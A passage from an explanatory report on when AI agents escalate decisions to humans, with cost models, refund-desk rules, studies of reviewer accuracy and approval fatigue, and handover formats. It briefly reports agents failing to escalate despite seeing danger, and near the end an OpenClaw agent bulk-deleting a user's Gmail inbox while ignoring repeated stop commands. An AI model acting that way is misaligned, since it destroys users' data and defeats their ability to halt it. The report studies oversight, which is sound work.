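|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
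| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask for missing information. The tests are strict, since a single unfilled gap means failure, and all four models now have successors. But the GPT models evidently could do the work and mostly guessed when they should have asked. Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward for relevant questions. It got better at both asking and solving tasks, and what it learned on one kind of task carried over to the other.

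### Triggers that need no confidence figure

Because an agent's confidence is so unreliable, a business can also set conditions under which the agent must escalate. *Think Before You Act* (2026) proposes that an agent stop and refer the decision to a person if a rule prohibits the action, if it isn't clear whether the action is allowed, or if the action can't be undone, even if it seems to comply with every rule.

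| Trigger | Errors it can catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible action | Any error that is still in the work at that point | Sends trivial cases too, such as a €3 refund |
| Spending limit | Expensive errors | Misses many small errors of the same kind |
| Conflicting records | Errors that contradict another source | Misses errors on which all the records agree |
| Repeated failed attempts | Loops and misdiagnosed problems | Reacts only after the agent has lost time |

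These conditions don't depend on the agent's assessment of its own work, so they can trigger a review even when the agent is confident but wrong. In the Northgate example, either the mismatched supplier names at step 12 or the missing invoice at step 19 would have triggered one.

A limit on attempts would stop an agent that keeps trying to fix the wrong thing, as in the failed coding runs described earlier. Applying it only requires counting attempts. In Lin and colleagues' household tasks, even the step number was a better guide than the agent's stated confidence.

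Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, compared the two approaches directly. They wrote 400 short healthcare scenarios in which the agent had to answer, ask for clarification, decline or escalate. In some, a fact was missing or two sources disagreed, and in others a danger sign appeared after the request. They tested five open models, the largest with 9.7 billion parameters.

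When told to watch for such problems, the models missed 32% to 97% of the cases they should have escalated. Adding a rule based on the models' stated confidence made no difference for any of them. Their confidence averaged between 83% and 95% and hardly changed when they were wrong. Zheng and colleagues then added a program that searched the text for signs of conflict, missing information and high risk, and overrode the model's choice when a combined score was high enough. Missed escalations fell to between 12% and 24%, but the system also escalated 7% to 17% of the cases that didn't need it. The score included the model's confidence, but leaving that out didn't make the results worse.

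When the models failed to escalate, they had often identified the danger. Gemma-3-4B, faced with a routine request for thyroid medication, listed the patient's new symptoms of an overactive thyroid but asked for clarification instead of escalating. Instructions to be careful reduced the share of necessary escalations Gemma made from 64% to 52%, because it asked questions instead. A fixed trigger avoids this problem because the model no longer decides whether to escalate.

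However, the program succeeded largely because Zheng and colleagues knew the test scenarios when they wrote its search terms. When they replaced 30 of the phrases with equivalents, such as "dyspnea" for "shortness of breath", the program detected none of them. It also raised an alarm at "pharmacy, lot number" because those words contain "arm" and "numb". Triggers based on structured data should be much more reliable, because a program can check whether an amount is above €200 or whether two account numbers match without interpreting any prose.

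A fixed trigger, such as a spending limit, can be derived from the cost threshold. If a wrong payment costs the whole amount $A$ and the reviewer makes no mistakes, the agent should act as long as the expected loss, $(1 - p)A$, is no more than the review cost, $L$, so its spending limit is $L/(1 - p)$. If a review costs €10, an agent that is right 95% of the time can pay up to €200 without review, and one that is right 98% of the time can pay up to €500.

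Some systems instead set the threshold to escalate a chosen share of cases. *LEASH* (2026), a method for agents that operate a computer, checks the agent's uncertainty at the start and at every action, and sets both thresholds so that roughly a target share of tasks goes to a stronger agent. The uncertainty scores only need to rank cases correctly for this to work. The approach also suits a team with limited time for reviews, but a fixed share ignores how serious each mistake would be.

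### A rule for a refund desk

For example, an online shop might use an agent to handle refund requests. Human review costs €10 per case, and reviewers decide 3% of cases wrongly. A refund paid by mistake costs its full amount, and a refund wrongly refused costs about €80 in complaints and lost business. These figures are invented, but a real shop could estimate each of them.

Before the agent works alone, staff check 200 of its decisions to pay for each kind of claim. The shop can't take the results at face value, because 200 cases leave some uncertainty. If 192 decisions were right, the true rate is probably between 92% and 98%, so the shop uses 92%. Including the reviewers' errors, the most that the agent may pay is

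$$A_{\max} = \frac{L}{1 - h - p}.$$

| Claim | Right decisions out of 200 | Cautious estimate of $p$ | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item arrived damaged, with a photo | 192 | 92% | €200 |
| Parcel never arrived | 180 | 85% | €83 |

If the shop had used the agent's observed accuracy of 96% for damaged items, the limit would have been €1,000. That rate is close to the reviewers' accuracy, so a small error in either rate changes the limit greatly.

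The complete rule is as follows.

1. Escalate immediately if the customer asks for a person, reports an injury, threatens legal action or wants the money sent to a different account from the one that paid.
2. Have a program compare the order, payment and delivery records with the claim. Escalate if they conflict. If a fact is missing, ask the customer once, and escalate if the answer doesn't supply it.
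3. If the agent wants to pay, check the amount against the limit for that kind of claim. Pay if it is within the limit, and otherwise escalate.
4. If the agent wants to refuse, let it do so only for kinds of claim where its past refusals were right at least $1 - 0.03 - 10/80 = 84.5\%$ of the time. Escalate the rest.
5. If a payment fails or times out, find out whether the money has left before trying again. Escalate after a second failure.
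6. Send a random 5% of the cases that the agent settled alone to a reviewer, and use the results to update the estimates.

Under this rule, the agent refunds a €45 lamp that arrived broken. It escalates a claim for a €150 parcel that never arrived, although it would refund the same amount for a damaged item. The shop leaves the agent's stated confidence out of the rule at first, but can add it later if the checked cases show that it separates right decisions from wrong ones.

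The rule doesn't use a customer's anger as a trigger for escalation, because by then it may be too late. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied an AI agent that answered customers of Alibaba's shopping site Taobao in August 2024, with human workers supervising. The study compared chats that began with the agent with similar chats that workers handled from the start.

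| Reason for the handover | Change in length of chat | Change in customers who came back with the same problem | Change in rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program detected a request beyond the agent's abilities | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| A program detected frustration or distrust | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| The worker chose to step in | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |

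Chats that end in frustration may have been harder from the start, so the table doesn't prove that an earlier handover would have helped. Still, handovers for frustration came later in the chat than the other two kinds, and the results support using triggers based on the problem itself, such as a missing record or a second failed payment.

An agent can sometimes ask a colleague a question instead of handing over the whole case. In the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), if a customer mentions cancelling an order but has two open, the agent can ask which one is meant, then finish the job itself. A question like this takes less time than a full review, so it is worth asking even when the agent is too confident to justify a review. The protocol lets the agent proceed with a default if nobody answers in time, which is reasonable for a draft reply but risky for a payment.

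To judge the desk's performance, the shop should count correct handovers separately from successes and failures, as *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) does. If handovers counted as failures, the agent would look better the more it guessed. The shop should also record the reason for each handover, because many handovers for the same reason can point to an unclear policy or a missing tool.

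The shop can also use the reasons to check whether each trigger is worth its cost. Suppose the delivery record shows that a €30 parcel arrived and the customer denies it. A review pays off only if the agent would be right in less than $1 - 0.03 - 10/30$, or about 64%, of such disputes. To estimate how often the agent would be right, the shop can have it record its own decision before handing over each case, then compare that with the reviewer's. For claims under €10, a review costs more than the refund, so the shop may prefer to pay them all, at least until customers notice and start making false claims.

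## What happens when a case reaches a human

Escalating a case prevents an error only if the person who receives it finds the problem. Reviewers often miss it, and each correct case they check leaves less time for the wrong ones.

### Ten thousand invoices

Suppose an agent processes 10,000 supplier invoices and makes an error in 3% of them, or 300. A flagging system catches 70% of the errors, which is 210, and raises a false alarm on 10% of the 9,700 correct invoices, which is 970. The reviewer receives 1,180 invoices, fewer than one in five of which is wrong. If she finds 60% of the errors in front of her, about the average for people who inspect spreadsheets, she catches

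$$10{,}000 \times 0.03 \times 0.70 \times 0.60 = 126.$$

The other 174 errors stay in the books. The system never flagged 90 of them, and the reviewer looked at 84 and passed them.

| Change | Invoices to review | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,180 | 126 | 174 |
| False alarm rate falls from 10% to 5% | 695 | 126 | 174 |
| Detection rate rises from 70% to 90% | 1,240 | 162 | 138 |
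| Reviewer finds 80% instead of 60% | 1,180 | 168 | 132 |

Improving review removes the most errors here. The number caught depends on the detection rate multiplied by the share of flagged errors the reviewer catches, so a one-point increase in the lower rate catches more errors. An extra percentage point of review catches 2.1 more errors, compared with 1.8 for detection. Improving only one rate can't remove every error, since a perfect reviewer would still leave 90 and a perfect flagging system would leave 120.

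In this calculation, halving the false alarms saves 485 reviews, or about 40 hours at five minutes each, though it catches no additional errors. If the reviewer spread the saved time over the remaining 695 invoices, she would have about eight and a half minutes for each, which might raise the share of errors she finds. Reviewing fewer correct invoices also gives her fewer chances to introduce errors. If she wrongly changes 2% of them, she adds about 19 errors at the higher false alarm rate and about 10 at the lower one.

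### Why reviewers miss errors

The calculation treats the 60% as fixed, but it probably depends on how many cases are wrong. In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden*, Karen Feigh (2026), citing Wolfe and colleagues (2005), gives the example of airport screeners, who miss rare threats more often than common ones because they easily conclude that a rare threat isn't there. Errors make up 3% of all invoices, 18% of flagged invoices, and 30% of flagged invoices once the false alarm rate is halved. Fewer false alarms might therefore make the reviewer more alert as well as less busy.

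A recent experiment shows how poorly people can review actions when almost all of them are safe. Claude Code can ask its user to approve each action, or it can use "auto mode", in which a program decides whether to allow it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* compares the two using 1,053 paid developers. Willison (2026), in a post of the same title, explains that the study replaced one ordinary permission prompt partway through each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 developers, or 13.6%, refused it. Developers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

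Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People caught only six that it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 instead of 937. Anthropic used these results to justify a change to its own product. Testers who are paid to run a session may also worry less about damage than people working on their own files, and responding to a prompt takes much less time than reviewing an invoice. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of wrong invoices a bookkeeper would catch, but the decline over a session is a reason to be wary of having her approve hundreds in a row.

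Reviewers also rely on a model's suggestions. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, such as whether an agent's plan was safe or which answer to a factual question was right. They took the most common answer among three people. In one condition, a Claude Sonnet model suggested up to three answers, each with a short reason.

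People's overall accuracy hardly changed, from 62.5% without the suggestions to 61.7% with them. But it fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items that Sonnet got wrong when working alone, and rose by 7.3 points on those it got right. A different kind of help, from a Gemini model, raised overall accuracy to 64.5% but lowered it from 36.2% to 21.8% on the items that Gemini got wrong. Accuracy therefore fell most in the cases where a business needs a human reviewer. Shi and colleagues call the comparison observational, so other differences between the conditions may explain part of the drop.

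Letting people choose from a list of Sonnet's answers didn't solve the problem. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another on the list was right, people picked the right one only 11% of the time on one set of items and 16% on another. They couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they weren't deferring to its ranking. The wrong answer may just have been more convincing.

Numbers can have a similar effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) in which people made pretrial decisions with or without a computer's risk score. The score did not make their decisions more accurate, and they tended to stay close to it. An agent that attaches "95% confident" to a wrong match could influence a bookkeeper in the same way.

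Reviewers also have difficulty knowing when to stop. Someone who writes a report usually knows when it is good enough, but as Feigh points out, a reviewer doesn't know whether the work contains an error, where it might be or what it would look like. Checking a short list of details against the purchase order, such as supplier, amount and bank account, gives an invoice review a clear end, but it can't cover errors that nobody thought to list.

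### The verification burden

Feigh uses the term "verification burden" for the time and mental effort it takes to check whether AI output is accurate and appropriate. She links the term to a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems, but traces the underlying problem to 1985, when the cognitive engineer David Woods described how automation takes over practical control of a task while a person remains responsible for the result.

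A reviewer who finds an error must also correct the work and check it again. Feigh cites research showing that the more effort a correction takes, the less likely people are to make it, even after spotting the mistake. When reviewers find nothing, the review can feel like wasted time, and they may gradually become less vigilant.

The burden also falls unevenly. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of university students, argues that a related "judgement burden" is heaviest for those who know least, because checking draws on prior knowledge of the subject. At work, the person who checks may not be the one who saved time by delegating, as *AI Debt* notes of generative AI in general. If a sales team uses an agent to draft orders and the accounts team has to correct them, measuring only the sales team's time will leave out the time spent on corrections.

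People can also misjudge whether AI saves them time. Feigh describes a randomised trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI but believed they had been faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how much time current agents save. It still suggests that timing the whole job, including the checks, is more reliable than asking staff whether the agent helps.

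Agents can reduce the burden by making it easier to decide what to skip. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which examines AI in regulated firms, finds that if a tool gives no indication of confidence, people must review all of its output because they have no basis for checking less. When the tool cited its sources and stated its confidence, the share they had to review fell to 49%, and errors stayed within the set limit in 17 of 20 configurations. The paper also reports that choosing the review threshold after the wrong answers are known understates the work by a factor of about 2.7. Suppliers could easily do this in a demonstration.

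### How often agents ask and people interrupt

The best field data come from software development. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people used Claude Code from late 2025 to early 2026. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn lasts from the user's message until the agent stops. Yet experienced users also let the agent act without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with roughly 20% for new users. They seem to approve fewer individual actions and instead step in when they see something going wrong.

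Claude Code stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Its most common reasons for stopping were quite different from people's most common reasons for interrupting.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
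| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude itself sorted these reasons, and Anthropic says the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. In nearly a third of the interruptions, people supplied something the agent lacked or had wrong, so it probably should have asked in many of those cases.

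Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) were surprised to find in *SWE-chat* that Claude Code asked for clarification much less often than Anthropic had reported. In almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs, it asked in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, and people interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. These developers are early adopters who work on public code, and the two studies may also define a request for clarification differently.

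Developers made only a small share of their corrections by interrupting the agent. After roughly 46% of prompts, they rejected the agent's work, corrected it or reported a failure once its turn was over. Correcting work afterwards suits code, which a developer can discard before using it, but works less well for a payment that has already left the bank. Anthropic judged that only 0.8% of its business customers' agent actions were irreversible, but nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so the share may be higher in a finance department.

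People also step in for reasons an agent couldn't have anticipated from its instructions. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), users interrupted agents stuck in repetitive loops and took over before the agents made mistakes they couldn't undo. Some users realised they preferred a certain brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choosing another.

The newest models differ widely in how often they ask questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who often leave out part of what they want. On information-finding tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while no other model exceeded 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, only 24% were about something the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already stated, and the rest had nothing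 to do with the requirements.

### Several agents and one person

An unnecessary question does more harm when other agents are waiting for the same person. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation. In its example, a purchasing manager has several agents, each handling one purchase and lacking one fact, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. The fact may be in the records of earlier orders, or only the manager may know it. In each period, an agent can search the records, send the manager a question, or do work that doesn't depend on the fact, such as calculating what each supplier would charge. The manager is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

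Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. Let $p$ be the initial chance that they do, and $\alpha$ the chance that one search finds the answer if it is there. After $k$ failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

$$q_k = \frac{p\alpha(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p(1-\alpha)^k}.$$

With $p = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, this chance starts at 30%, then falls to 21%, 14%, 8%, 4% and 2%.

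For an agent that has finished all its other work, the best policy sets two thresholds for the number of failed searches. The agent should search until it reaches the asking threshold, then send its question to the manager. While the question is waiting, the agent should keep searching whenever the manager is unavailable, until it reaches the stopping threshold. If it finds the answer in the meantime, it withdraws the question.

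While the question is waiting, another search is worthwhile as long as

$$q_k\left(\eta + \frac{w}{a}\right) > c,$$

where $\eta$ is the cost of the manager's time to answer, $w$ the cost of each period of delay, $a$ the chance that she is available in a period and $c$ the cost of a search. A successful search saves her the answer and saves the agent an average wait of $1/a$ periods. If an answer and a period of delay each cost 1, a search costs 0.1 and the manager is available half the time, success saves 3. The agent should then search as long as its chance of success is above 3.3%, which means until five searches have failed.

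The asking threshold also depends on the cost of interrupting the manager with a new question. In the same example, the agent should ask at once if that cost is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, and after three failed searches if it is 8.

An agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner. An agent with nothing else to do wastes time while it waits for an answer, so it may as well try the records first, but one that still has prices to calculate can ask immediately and calculate them while it waits. In one of the paper's examples, an extra period of work raises the chance that the manager has to answer, from 50% to 75%, although both agents are behaving optimally. A business that judges agents by how rarely they ask would wrongly mark down the agent with more work.

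Which question the manager should answer first depends on all the questions that are waiting. Suppose she is always available and three purchases are blocked:

- Purchase A is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period, and there is a 75% chance that its answer is in the records.
- Purchase B has a delay cost of 1 and a 10% chance.
- Purchase C has a delay cost of 0.5, and only the manager knows the answer.

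If only A and B are waiting, the manager should answer A first, for an expected total cost of 6.10 instead of 6.135. If C is waiting too, she should start with B, for an expected total cost of 7.36 instead of 7.65, because A will probably find its own answer in the meantime and leave her free to answer C in the next period. No score calculated for each question separately can produce the right order in both cases. The order is simple only when none of the agents can find its own answer or do other work, and she should then answer the question with the highest delay cost first.

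Wang, Liu and Wang used these results to build a method that estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the method's cost was on average 0.07% above the lowest possible, and 18% to 31% below that of three simple rules, such as always asking. In a small test with agents running on GPT-6.1-sol, coordination helped most when the manager was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive. In that case, the method cost 11.2% less than a version that ignored the queue, although the saving varied greatly between the ten sets of tasks. It saved nothing when searches were expensive but the manager was always available.

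In the model, the manager always answers correctly and an agent never acts on a guess. If a busy manager gives hasty answers, asking her could be much less valuable than it is in the model. The method also needs estimates of how often she is available and how often searches succeed. When those estimates were wrong, its cost rose to as much as 10.3% above the lowest possible.

### What to hand over

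A good handover reduces the work of understanding the case without making the decision look settled. If the Northgate agent had escalated its payment before posting it, it could have sent the bookkeeper this note:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Does this €4,800 payment belong to Northgate Supplies or Northgate Services? |
| Evidence | The bank record says only "Northgate". Both suppliers have an open invoice for €4,800. Links to both invoices. |
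| What the agent tried | It looked for an invoice number in the payment reference and found none. |
| Current state | The agent has not posted the payment. |
| Default | If nobody answers by Friday, the payment stays unposted and the agent finishes the other 39. |

The bookkeeper can't answer the question in the note by clicking "approve". The note also leaves out the agent's own choice. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that she would be more likely to catch a wrong match if she formed a view first, though they didn't test showing the model's answer afterwards. The default is safe because it changes nothing in the ledger.

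Even a short question should include the evidence the person needs to answer it. In one failure from *PersonaCUABench*, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and every attempt failed. The agent could have avoided this by including the available year in its question. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) recommends that agents state the assumptions they are acting on and ask only when the answer would change what happens next. Too many questions can also hurt the agent's own work. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), some clarification improved results on airline and retail tasks, but further clarification worsened them by filling the conversation with irrelevant text.

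The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* proposes a standard format for handovers, so that the details aren't scattered across chats and ticket comments. In its refund example, an agent retrieves the order history, drafts a reply and proposes a credit that exceeds a policy limit, so the case goes to a reviewer. She edits the reply, changes the amount and records the reason as a goodwill adjustment. Her new amount exceeds a second limit, so another reviewer has to agree before a different agent issues the credit.

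CHAP records each of these events in a log that participants can add to but not rewrite. It stores the reviewer's edit as a list of exact changes, together with her reason, and distinguishes an agent that declined to decide from one that ran out of time.

CHAP is a draft design. Its developers have written two working versions of the software and checked that both follow the specification, but they have not tested whether reviewers who receive cases in this format catch more errors or work faster.

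A handover also has to stop the agent from acting on the disputed case. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists failed handovers among the ways people lose control of agents. In one incident, an agent built with OpenClaw, a program for running personal assistants, began deleting a user's Gmail inbox in bulk and carried on despite repeated commands to stop. For payments, it is safer for the accounting system to block the transaction until the reviewer releases it, so that the hold doesn't depend on the agent obeying a message.
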